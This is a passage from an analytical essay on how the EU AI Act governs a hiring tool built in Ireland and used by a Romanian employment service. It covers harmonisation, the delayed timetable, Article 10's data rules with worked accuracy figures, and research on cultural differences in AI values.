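Recital 1 and the way the Act copies EU product law give good support to the claim that providers' duties are fully harmonised. Article 79 complicates this, because it lets a national authority act against a system that endangers people's rights and have it withdrawn from the market. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to interpret that power narrowly, though he admits this is partly speculation. If he is wrong, countries have more room than he thinks, but that hardly damages his conclusion.

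Public bodies are also clearly free not to use AI. Article 27 applies "prior to deploying" a system, and no article of the Act requires anyone to deploy one.

The comparison with shop hours is more doubtful, because the Court has dealt separately with rules on how people may use a product. Italy banned motorcycles from towing trailers. In 2009 the Court held that the ban obstructed trade, since few people buy a trailer they may not use, but accepted it for road safety. A rule against using hiring software looks more like the trailer ban than like a rule on opening hours. Also, *Keck* concerned goods, while a company that runs its tool online is probably selling a service. In 1995 the Court declined to apply *Keck* to a Dutch ban on cold-calling by financial firms.

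Gill-Pedro answers the later cases on use by arguing that the trailer ban changed what consumers did, whereas a public body deciding whether to buy software is itself the consumer. This argument works well for a single employment service deciding on its own. He accepts that it might fail if a country's authorities coordinated their decisions in a way that divided the market, and he excludes complete bans from his argument.

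The argument is weakest where it moves from a single public body to a whole country. A public body can choose to hesitate before buying a tool, but a law that made every Romanian authority carry out a longer assessment would also bind authorities that wanted to buy the tool next week. It would therefore be a national restriction on use, and recital 1 refers to "use". The Act's drafting supports this reading. Where lawmakers wanted to let countries go further, as with workers and facial recognition, they said so, and Article 27 has no such provision. Gill-Pedro relies on a 2019 judgment about paid leave in Finland, in which the Court held that leave beyond the EU minimum was a matter for national law. But the EU directive on working time expressly allows more generous national rules.

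But a recital can't create a prohibition that the articles lack, and a longer assessment delays the use of a tool without forbidding it. Countries also had duties to protect human rights, under their constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, long before the AI Act. On balance, the argument is convincing for a public body acting on its own, and plausible but uncertain for a national law that binds all public bodies. A country that wanted to extend the assessment to private employers would do better to rely on the workers' exception. The Court of Justice could settle the matter, but Article 27 does not yet apply, so a suitable case may take years to reach it.

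The Romanian service doesn't need to wait for the Court. As a customer, it can require in its tender that the tool give reasons in Romanian and Hungarian, and buy from someone else if the Irish company can't deliver. Procurement law allows it to set strict requirements as long as it doesn't favour Romanian suppliers. It can therefore obtain a feature by contract that the Romanian parliament probably could not impose on the company by law.

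### The room left to companies

Companies have the same duties in every EU country, but they have some freedom because many of those duties depend on terms that the provider is the first to interpret. Article 10 requires its data practices to be "appropriate for the intended purpose" and its data sets to be "sufficiently representative". Article 9 requires it to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges this. The Act contains no measures or thresholds for testing the system, so the provider must set its own in advance and test against them.

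Suppose the Irish company decides before testing that its tool may overlook a certificate in at most 2% of files. Among the 300 applicants for the accounts post in Cluj, that would allow for six people whose certificates were overlooked, like the bookkeeper's. The Romanian parliament can't lower the limit to 1%. A supervisor could argue that 2% is not appropriate for a public service whose users have nowhere else to go, and a court might agree. But the supervisor would be challenging the company's own number after the event, relying largely on documents the company had written.

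Smuha, quoted by Gill-Pedro, describes the result as a high "margin of appreciation" for the actors that the Act should regulate. In human rights law, the phrase refers to the discretion that international judges leave to national authorities, on the theory that they know their own societies. It is much less clear that a software company in Dublin knows Romanian society. Gill-Pedro adds that companies often lack expertise in fundamental rights and have little incentive to acquire it, because when the tool wrongly rejects someone, that person bears most of the harm.

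He is right about the incentives, though a company that sells to public bodies also has customers who can refuse to buy. Lawmakers probably could not have avoided open terms altogether, because the same articles cover hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. Harmonised standards should eventually narrow the choices, as should the guidelines the Commission must issue on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems.

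Deployers have some discretion too. Article 26 requires the employment service to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but leaves it free to organise its resources. The service therefore largely decides whether a caseworker has ten minutes or thirty seconds for each file, and that may matter more to the bookkeeper than anything the company decides.

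### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Very little of this binds the makers of hiring tools yet. Under the original timetable, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would have started on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission (2025) was still telling companies to expect the whole Act to apply by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. According to its recitals, the rules were postponed because of the missing standards and because some countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

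| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, the definitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-made content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
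| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date comes from a grace period for systems already on the market. If the Irish company lawfully sells one copy of its tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption has no end date for private customers, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until then, a service that bought the older version may also not have to assess how the tool affects people's rights.

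The exemption may not last long in practice for private customers, because few software companies leave a product unchanged for years and a new ranking model would probably count as a significant change. But the rule rewards a company for selling early and then not changing the design, even if the design could be improved. It also gives Gill-Pedro's argument some practical importance, because a Romanian service that wanted to protect jobseekers before 2030 might have to carry out the assessment voluntarily.

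### What the Irish company has to do now

The bans already apply. The ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. It probably covers recruitment, so if the tool includes video interviews, it may not claim to detect whether an applicant is nervous or enthusiastic. It also may not deduce someone's religion, ethnicity or trade union membership from their face or voice. If applicants can ask a chatbot questions, the transparency duties also apply to the chatbot.

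The company and the employment service must also take measures to support the development of AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of the systems they work with, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Until this duty became weaker in July, they had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as best they could.

Data protection and equality law apply in full alongside the Act. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used to help make a decision about them does not start until December 2027, so until then the bookkeeper has to rely mainly on her rights under data protection law, including those on decisions made solely by automated means.

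The amendment also added Article 4a, which gives the company clearer permission to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The company can use this permission straight away, for example to check whether the tool ranks Roma applicants lower than others with the same qualifications. But it must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

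Everything else can legally wait until December 2027, but a sensible company would start earlier, by describing the tool's intended purpose. The Act's requirements for data, tests and thresholds depend on that purpose, so the company can't tell whether its data are "sufficiently representative" until it has written down whose applications the tool will process, and where.

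## Describing the setting of use and matching the data to it

After writing down the tool's purpose, the company lists the misuse it can foresee, describes the setting of use, compares its data with that setting and records the gaps. It then either collects more data or limits the tool's use. The AI Act's definitions and data rules make little sense in any other order, though the Act does not set these steps out as a sequence.

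### Writing down the purpose and the likely misuse

A marketing department might describe the tool as software that helps organisations find the right people. Nobody could choose data on that basis. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the purpose as important for judging whether a system meets the requirements, as well as for classifying it. They expect a description "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use", and a provider that sells into several contexts should describe them. For Romania, the company might write:

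> The tool ranks applications for office jobs. It reads CVs and certificates in Romanian, Hungarian and English, including photographed documents. Caseworkers in public employment offices use the ranking to decide which files to read first, and they read every file before rejecting an applicant.

Each phrase gives the company something to do. "Hungarian" means it needs CVs in Hungarian, and "photographed documents" means the tool has to handle a certificate photographed at an angle. The last clause describes what the caseworkers do, and the company should check whether it is true, because a caseworker who sends an employer the top 20 of 300 applicants has probably not opened the other 280 files.

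Such doubts belong in the list of foreseeable misuse. Besides caseworkers who never open the lower files, it might include a manager who forwards the scores to employers as the state's official judgment of each person. Spending half a day in an employment office would probably produce a better list than holding a workshop in Dublin.

The list also affects the tests. If caseworkers don't open the lower files, nobody will correct a mistake about the person in 212th place. The company therefore has to measure how often the ranking itself is wrong, without assuming that caseworkers will catch the errors.

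### The four adjectives in Article 10(4)

Article 10(4) requires data sets to take into account the characteristics particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" for which the provider intends the system, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". The Act defines none of the four adjectives, and a summary in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official online edition of the text, repeats them without explanation.

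Two of the four terms, "geographical" and "functional", are fairly easy to interpret. The geographical setting includes where applicants went to school and which authorities issued their certificates. The functional setting is the tool's role in the office's procedure, and ranking people for a first look requires different data from predicting who will still be in the post a year later. "Contextual" could include almost anything, while "behavioural" presumably refers to what people do, such as photographing their documents or stopping at the twentieth name.

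Official guidance has not gone much further. The draft guidelines leave the requirements for high-risk systems to forthcoming European Commission guidelines. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards and the extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

CEN/CENELEC's standard on data, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is still a draft. It defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) lists the standard's main chapters as they stood in June 2025, when Davenport was convening the group writing the standard. The chapters cover matters such as governance, raw data, labels and maintenance. None has a heading about the setting of use, though the text under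 those headings may still cover it.

### Whether the setting includes culture

A lawyer for the company could point out that lawmakers put "cultural diversity" in the non-binding recital 27 but left the word "cultural" out of Article 10.

Article 10(4) is better read as covering cultural habits that affect the data. If applicants around Cluj open with their family and home town, or think it rude to praise themselves, that is behaviour particular to a place, and a tool trained on boastful CVs will misread it. The aim of the data rules supports this reading. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025), which applies the Act to AI that works with geographic data, uses recital 67 to link representative data to non-discrimination, and in particular to the aim of not excluding specific groups. It would also be odd if a provider had to allow for a region's certificates but could ignore how people there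 write about themselves.

Data can't settle a disagreement about values. A thousand Romanian applicants' files will show how often people leave work to nurse a parent, but not whether the gap in employment should count against them. Past hiring decisions wouldn't settle that either, because they would show only what recruiters preferred.

Article 10(2)(d) comes closest to addressing this problem in the Act. It requires a provider's data practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data are supposed to measure. A label that marks everyone an employer once hired as a good candidate contains such an assumption. If the company writes the assumption down and shows it to someone in Cluj, that person can object to it, but the article has no rule for deciding who is right.

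The main American framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US standards agency NIST, mentions norms directly. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" runs throughout, and work on a particular system normally starts with "map". Under the first item in "map", an organisation should understand and document the system's intended purposes, its settings of use, and the "context-specific laws, norms and expectations" that apply there. Norms and expectations cover more of culture than "behavioural" does, because a town may expect a daughter to give up her job for a sick parent whether or not most daughters do. By the end of "map", the organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system.

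However, the framework is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by skipping the map function, although the Indian firm could require it in its contract with the Irish company. NIST is also revising version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction doesn't change the idea of starting from context, but the next version may offer less help with discrimination.

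### Comparing the data with the setting

Article 10(3) sets the general test for the data. Data sets for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Several data sets may meet the test together, so the Irish company can keep its existing data and add a smaller Romanian set.

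Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, suggested that standards could specify which statistical properties to measure in which contexts. For comparison, they describe an EU specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It fixes the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople carry out the test, what they must record and the thresholds the test has to pass. Makers of hiring tools have nothing like it, so the company has to do the comparison by its own lights. For Cluj, the result might look like this:

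| Part of the setting | What the company finds in Cluj | What its data contain | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical | Certificates from Romanian, Hungarian and Moldovan schools | Mostly Irish and British certificates | Collect examples of each and draw up a conversion table |
| Contextual | Many applicants who have been out of work for over a year | Mainly people moving from one job to another | Get files from the employment service and test long gaps separately |
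| Behavioural | Applicants who upload photographs of their documents | Typed CVs and clean scans | Collect photographs, or have the service ask applicants to type in their certificates |
| Functional | Caseworkers choosing whom to send to employers | Records of whom employers hired | Ask caseworkers to judge a sample of files |

Such a table also records gaps. Article 10(2)(h) requires a provider to identify the gaps "that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and work out how to address them. A sensible provider would record other gaps too, because it can't tell which are serious until it has measured their effect.

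A gap can cause harm early in the process. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a list of questions for makers of recruitment systems. A typical tool, as they describe it, first extracts structured information from the CV and the job description, then turns both into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the text is about. It scores and ranks applicants by how close their vector is to the job's. If the tool doesn't recognise a *bacalaureat* at the extraction stage, it will treat the applicant from then on as someone without a school certificate, and the caseworker will see only a low score.

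### How a good average hides a gap

Suppose the company tests how often the tool correctly judges whether an applicant meets a job's minimum requirements, using the judgement of experienced caseworkers as the reference. The tool is right for 92% of applicants with familiar certificates and for 70% of those with unfamiliar ones. Among the Irish applicants on whom the company first tested it, 5% have unfamiliar certificates, so the overall accuracy is:

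0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 70% = 90.9%

In Cluj, 40% of applicants have unfamiliar certificates:

0.60 × 92% + 0.40 × 70% = 83.2%

The software and its accuracy within each group are the same in both places, and only the mix of applicants differs. Of 300 applicants in Cluj, the tool would misjudge about 50, 36 of whom would have unfamiliar certificates. A claim in the brochure of over 90% accuracy in Irish tests would still be true.

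Even 83.2% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the tool works as well on unfamiliar certificates in Cluj as it does in Ireland. If the unfamiliar certificates in the Irish data come mostly from other English-speaking countries, the tool will probably do worse on Romanian ones.

To foresee the drop, the company has to know the 70%, and a random sample of Irish applicants is an expensive way to find it. The usual formula for the number of people needed to estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is:

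*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* at 0.70 and *m* at 0.05, the company needs about 323 applicants, all with unfamiliar certificates. Only one Irish applicant in twenty has such a certificate, so the company would have to draw about 6,460 people at random to find enough. At five minutes a file, caseworkers would need about 540 hours to judge them all. If someone first picked out 323 files by certificate, caseworkers could judge those in 27 hours.

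A random sample of 1,000 Irish applicants would contain only about 50 people with unfamiliar certificates. The margin of error for that group would be about 13 points either way, so a measured 70% would be compatible with anything from 57% to 83%. In Cluj, a random sample of about 810 would contain enough such people for the 5-point margin. Local files can therefore provide this information from fewer records, if the employment service is willing and legally able to share them.

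The company can easily pick out files by certificate because the certificate is in the file. Checking results by ethnic origin is harder because it requires sensitive data that the company may use only under strict conditions. In either case, whether 70% is good enough depends on the company's risk acceptability criteria, which it can apply only if it has the figure.

### Collecting data or limiting the use

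Once the company has found the gap, it can collect Romanian data or limit the tool to applicants whose certificates it knows. The law gives it a reason to collect the data. Under Article 42(1), in the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a system complies with the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data "reflecting" its intended setting. *Recital 122*, in an online copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this presumption applies "without prejudice to the use of harmonised standards", so the company can rely on the presumption without waiting for the data standard.

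The presumption helps the company less than it seems to, because its condition is almost the same as the requirement. To be presumed to have taken the setting into account, the company must show that its data reflect the setting. It probably gains something in a dispute, since an inspector would then have to explain what the data had missed. But the presumption covers only Article 10(4). A tool trained entirely on Romanian hiring records might accurately reflect recruiters' prejudice against Roma applicants, and Article 10(2) would still require the company to look for that bias.

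The presumption also requires training and testing on such data. A company that trained its tool on Irish files and tested it in Cluj would have to prove compliance in the ordinary way. Companies that build on someone else's language model have a harder time. Punzi and colleagues describe how hard it is for makers of recruitment tools to get the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance when they use another company's general-purpose model without further training. The Irish company could test such a tool on Romanian files, but it probably couldn't show that the model's training data reflected Cluj, because it wouldn't know what those data were.

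Limiting the use is quicker, but it moves the work to the employment service. If the tool doesn't cover unfamiliar certificates, caseworkers have to read 120 of the 300 files themselves and fit those applicants into a ranked list of the other 180. A busy office might put the 120 at the bottom of the list. The company should foresee that too, since it would leave these applicants worse off than a tool that misjudged 30% of them.

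### Purposes that are too narrow or too wide

Because Article 10 measures data against the purpose, a company can improve the match by rewriting the purpose. The Irish company might say that its tool is for people with Irish or British certificates, typed CVs in English and no gaps in employment. Its data would then fully match the purpose, but the purpose would cover hardly anyone who registers at the Cluj office.

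The company's own sales material is an obstacle because it also counts towards the purpose. If its salespeople offer the tool to Romanian employment offices, an authority can conclude that the company intended it for the people who use those offices. The European Commission says something similar about classification in the draft guidelines, where a clause excluding high-risk uses doesn't help a provider whose overall presentation promotes those uses. The same reasoning ought to apply to a clause that excludes most of a customer's applicants.

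Lawyers may also be sceptical of such exclusions. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess compliance, and legal experts scored sample documentation for it against Article 10. One system relied on data from city transport agencies, mostly from urban areas, and its documentation put suburbs and outlying neighbourhoods out of scope. The expert thought there was only a moderate probability that the system complied, because the data were not representative enough.

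A purpose can also be too broad. No data set could represent applicants for any office job in the world, so a company that claimed this purpose would be tempted to use data from one place to represent another, such as Polish files for Romania. An expert in *AIReg-Bench* criticised documentation that did this despite known differences between the places, and thought it probably did not comply. The expert still withheld the lowest score, because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements" and the minimum for compliance was unclear. A company could therefore match its data to the setting badly without clearly breaking the law.

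It would be safer to write a separate description for each market and publish that market's accuracy figures with it. The Romanian service could then see the 83.2% figure before buying the tool.

### Moving the tool to a new country

Suppose instead that the company sells the tool for use in Ireland only, and an Irish recruitment agency starts using it at a branch in Cluj. Article 25 lists the cases in which a deployer takes on a provider's duties, including when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The agency has probably done none of these, because the tool was already high-risk and nobody has changed the software.

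The agency would probably be breaking its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions for use. But neither the agency nor the company, which never intended the tool for Romania, would have a clear duty to collect Romanian data and retrain the tool. The company has to consider the risk if it could have foreseen the move, and its customer's branch in Cluj is fairly strong evidence that it could have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify who is responsible.

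One documented case of such a move is a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, trained mainly on images from India and the United States. Google's researchers and their Thai partners tested it on more than 25,000 images from Thailand's national screening programme, and it found about 97% of the cases that needed a referral. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its later use in Thai clinics, where it rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and patients whose images the system rejected faced a trip to a specialist elsewhere.

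This figure concerns the share of images the system could use, not its accuracy in grading them. The earlier test used Thai images, so the geographical setting was right, but it included only images good enough to grade. A company could make the same mistake with the hiring tool by testing it on Romanian files but leaving out every certificate the software could not read, including the bookkeeper's photographed one.

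## Finding out what the values mean to the people affected

The company can learn from Romanian files what a photographed certificate looks like, but not what the bookkeeper in Cluj thinks the employment service owes her. Suppose the Dublin team's specification for the tool defines privacy as each applicant deciding who sees her file, and fairness as equal scores for applicants with equal qualifications. Can the Romanian service and the Indian firm assume that their applicants would define these words the same way?

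EU data protection law settles part of this for the service. It gives people in Cluj and Dublin the same individual rights, which the service has to respect whatever the local custom is. But somebody still has to ask jobseekers whether they think a career gap should count, and whether they would rather hear about a rejection from a person, because the service can't learn that from the law.

### Fourteen experts in ten countries

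In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues put a similar question to people who work on AI and know a particular culture well. They contacted 62 candidates by email and social media, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three of the 14 were from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewers listed five common values and asked each expert to define them "based on your cultural context". They then asked open questions about the risks and benefits of AI and about values missing from the list.

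| Value | How the experts described it | What this could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Families and communities work it out together, partly to protect their reputation | A file may contain facts about relatives that the applicant does not feel free to share alone |
| Transparency | People can question a decision, trace it, and so trust whoever made it | A caseworker who can answer questions may matter more than a description of the model |
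| Fairness | People can get access to the system, and its data and designers include people like them | Jobseekers without a smartphone need a way to apply |
| Explainability | Explanations use local languages and familiar examples | Reasons in Hungarian, in the words a caseworker would use |
| Bias | Outsiders impose their norms, besides using unbalanced data | A team in Dublin sets the penalty for a career gap |

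One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool could know that it was going to rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uneasy about sharing their data.

Interviews with 14 experts can still refute the assumption that everyone means the same thing by a value, because that takes only a few clear counterexamples. They can't show how common each meaning is, and Oguine and colleagues warn against treating them as representative accounts of the experts' cultures. One Kenyan specialist can't speak for Kenya, and AI specialists in any country may not think like jobseekers. None of the 14 was from India, Romania or Ireland.

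The question also invited cultural answers, because an expert asked to define fairness "based on your cultural context" will look for something distinctive about that context. The study didn't put the same question to a comparison group, such as unemployed people in Limerick, who might also say that a service they can't reach is unfair. Its clearest statement about Māori privacy comes from a participant listed as being in Bangladesh. This may be a labelling mistake, but if it isn't, the study's best evidence about Māori views came from an outsider.

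### What 829 users preferred

Interviews can uncover what a value means to people, but measuring how much they care about it takes a larger sample. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues ran a choice experiment with 246 people in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They took 11 principles from an earlier review of 84 ethics frameworks and described each in two or three short phrases. Each participant imagined one of three situations (medical treatment, a bank loan or a course of study), then chose 11 times between two AI systems, each with four randomly selected principles.

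The researchers estimated a score for each principle from these choices. Privacy came first with 0.226, followed by justice and fairness with 0.176 and transparency with 0.155. Sustainability scored 0.016, and solidarity was the baseline at zero. The model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

*e*^0.226 / (1 + *e*^0.226) = 0.556

If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, people would choose the one offering privacy about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest preference.

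The scores varied by country and application. Privacy scored 0.372 in Australia and 0.076 in China. Germans did not differ significantly from the average on any principle. The score for avoiding harm rose by 0.150 when the system was medical and fell by 0.093 when it assessed loans. The score for fairness rose by 0.114 for loans, making it the most important principle there. Hiring was not among the applications, but loan assessment is probably the closest to it, since in both cases a stranger decides whether someone gets what they applied for.

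In this survey, the type of application mattered about as much as the country. The largest shift from the average was 0.196 for a country (Australia) and 0.150 for an application (medicine), both on avoiding harm. The country figure is slightly higher, but the Chinese participants came from a different survey panel and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans. Among the three countries that shared a panel, the widest gap was 0.267, between Australia and the United States on avoiding harm. The gap between medicine and loans on the same principle was 0.243.

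Neither country nor application explains much of what people chose. On a measure of fit where zero means no better than guessing, a model that ignored both scored 0.027, and adding them raised this to 0.046. Sorting people into four groups by their choices alone raised it to 0.073. One group (13%) cared mainly about privacy and another (8%) mainly about safety. A third (32%) gave moderate weight to almost everything, and the largest (47%) showed hardly any preference except that developers accept responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this last group trusts institutions to handle the ethics. Some of its members may instead have answered without much thought, since random answers would produce much the same scores. Either way, asking an applicant a few questions would reveal more about her priorities than knowing that she is German.

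The method also can't detect differences in meaning. Every participant read that fairness included preventing bias and being able to appeal, and that privacy meant protecting the user's data. Someone who thinks of privacy as a family matter could rate only the individual version, so a low score might mean that she disliked the definition.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer experiment, surveyed a much better sample of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents chose between ways of regulating AI that differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The Indian firm could copy the sampling, but the survey was about regulation,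 so the choices don't show what the firm's applicants would consider a fair ranking.

### The argument that universal principles fail

Critics of the international frameworks use findings like these to support a larger claim. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The frameworks' authors relied on Western assumptions, above all that the individual comes first.
2. People elsewhere understand the same values differently.
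3. A system that follows the authors' meaning will therefore treat those people badly by their own standards.
4. So each culture should decide for itself which values AI systems have to respect.

The first step is partly right about who wrote the frameworks, but it exaggerates the differences in content. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 include privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and fairness, much like Western texts. But shared words prove little, so the second step needs evidence about what they mean. The interviews supply some, though not enough to show how widespread the differences are.

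The third step depends on what kind of difference is involved, and critics often run three kinds together:

- People may share a value but live with different facts. An applicant in Pune who shares a phone with her brothers may want to keep a rejection private just as much as an applicant in Dublin does, but a text message won't do that for her. A password-protected page would.
- People may rank the same values differently. Someone who has been unemployed for two years may want the service to show her file to every employer in the county, while someone who is secretly looking for a better job wants very few people to see it. Both care about privacy and about work, and a setting for each applicant would satisfy both.
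- People may hold different values. If a family believes that a relative's illness is for the whole family to disclose, then a form that asks only the applicant for consent leaves out something they care about. No improvement to the form's wording will fix this, because someone has to decide whether the family has a claim at all.

Much of what the 14 experts described concerns facts. If people can't reach a service because they lack electricity or a phone, the team in Dublin would also consider it unfair by its own definition once it knew about the problem. Collective privacy is different because it challenges the definition itself.

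The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Brey (2007), in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?*, separates the evidence that cultures differ in their attitudes to privacy from the question of whether moral claims need a different justification in each culture. If two towns disagree about whether mothers should work nights, it doesn't follow that both are right. Also, some person or institution has to decide in a culture's name, and other members may object.

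Ess (2020) describes a basic form of ethical pluralism in which people who find no common ground let their differences stand. This would work between Cluj and Pune, because the company can ship different settings to each, but not within Cluj, where the tool has to put 300 people with different values into one order.

### Ubuntu and Māori data governance

The critics' strongest examples are traditions that start from relationships between people. One is Ubuntu, a body of ethical thought from southern Africa, often expressed in the saying that a person is a person through other people. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI developers inherited a Western view of the person as a rational individual. He links that view to a history in which those in power denied full personhood to colonised peoples and to women. His subtitle presents Ubuntu as "an Ethical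 and Human Rights Framework", so he is trying to keep human rights but give them a different foundation.

Ubuntu would broaden what counts as harm from the hiring tool. Even if the company showed that each of the 300 scores was accurate, someone reasoning from Ubuntu would still ask what happens to a village whose residents the service never puts forward, and to the people there who depend on one another's wages. The question is a good one, but Ubuntu doesn't set a threshold for acceptable harm, any more than "fairness" does.

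Māori data governance is closer to a set of working rules. *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty*, published in 2018 by the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga, makes whoever holds data about Māori accountable to the communities the data came from as well as to individuals. It requires individuals' privacy rights to be balanced against the group's interests, and in some contexts the group's rights prevail. This directly contradicts the Dublin definition. The approach is also practical, because Māori tribes have institutions that can give or refuse consent.

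The service cannot learn from either tradition what people in Cluj believe, but the Māori rules help it identify a problem it would miss if it relied on individual consent. Suppose the company checks whether its tool ranks Roma applicants lower, as the amended AI Act allows under strict conditions, and publishes the result. Even if every applicant in the test agreed to take part, the result could harm Roma who never applied. The company should discuss publication with Roma organisations before it runs the test. It would have to work out which ones, since no single organisation represents all Roma in Romania.

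### Human rights as a minimum, and culture as an excuse

One reply to the critics is that the world already has a shared minimum. Chatham House, the London policy institute, calls human rights an "existing and flexible baseline for AI governance" that most initiatives have overlooked. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) distinguishes "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery and arbitrary killing, from "thick" rights that lack universal agreement. Governments accused of violating thin rights seldom cite culture as a defense. Even with thick rights, cultures often differ more in their priorities than in the content of the rights. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) considers how global standards could be based on human rights agreements and still allow for such differences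 in priority.

This reply has two difficulties. *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* discusses the long-standing complaint that universal rights fail to accommodate local values. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can't replace ethics. The Declaration includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment, for example, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many places the hiring tool should drop an applicant for a two-year career gap. Rights rule out some answers, such as marking down women, but leave many others open.

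Human rights advocates also worry about who invokes culture. In the 1990s, several Asian governments answered criticism of their human rights records by arguing that rights were specific to the West. Li (2004), in *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, observes that this argument implies Asian societies should not adopt norms from other cultures. Yet few governments have rejected stock exchanges or the modern state because they came from another culture.

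*Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (Wong, 2020) argues that cultural values are essential to a human rights approach to AI, for both philosophical and practical reasons. When an appeal to culture seems suspicious, it is better to check whether the people it disadvantages agree with it than to ignore culture altogether. If employers say that their town doesn't want mothers to work nights, the service can ask the mothers whether they agree.

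ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply more hopefully that many apparent clashes of values are misunderstandings. They drew on a 2019 workshop of British, Chinese and Japanese scholars. In November 2019 a Chinese ministry banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards, though Westerners often assume that Chinese people care little about privacy. China's social credit system consisted of separate schemes, some aimed at fraud and official corruption, but Western commentators described it as a single score for every citizen.

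The examples correct real errors, but the privacy example is weaker than it seems, because banning apps restricts companies, while much of the Western concern is about surveillance by the state. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves accept that deep disagreements remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

Their most useful suggestion for the hiring tool is to seek agreement on practice without requiring agreement on reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A trade unionist, a priest and an employer in Cluj might all accept that caring for a parent should not lower an applicant's rank, the unionist because of equality, the priest because of family duty and the employer because accountants are scarce. A tester could check this rule by adding a two-year caring gap to a file and seeing whether its rank changes, so it avoids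 the critics' objection that rules reached in this way can be too vague to mean anything.

### Ways of asking, and how they fail

The service has several ways to look for such agreement, and none is both cheap and reliable.

| Method | What the service could learn | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Meanings that nobody in Dublin thought of | Weeks or months; 14 interviews took Oguine and colleagues seven months | Articulate people with free time stand in for everyone |
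| Choice survey | How people trade one value against another | Hundreds of paid participants, plus careful translation | Fixed wording hides different meanings |
| Local expert | Obvious blunders, within days | A consultant's fee | One person's opinion passes for a nation's |
| Workshop with jobseekers and caseworkers | Where groups disagree, and why | Paid time, travel and interpreters | Jobseekers may not contradict officials who handle their cases |

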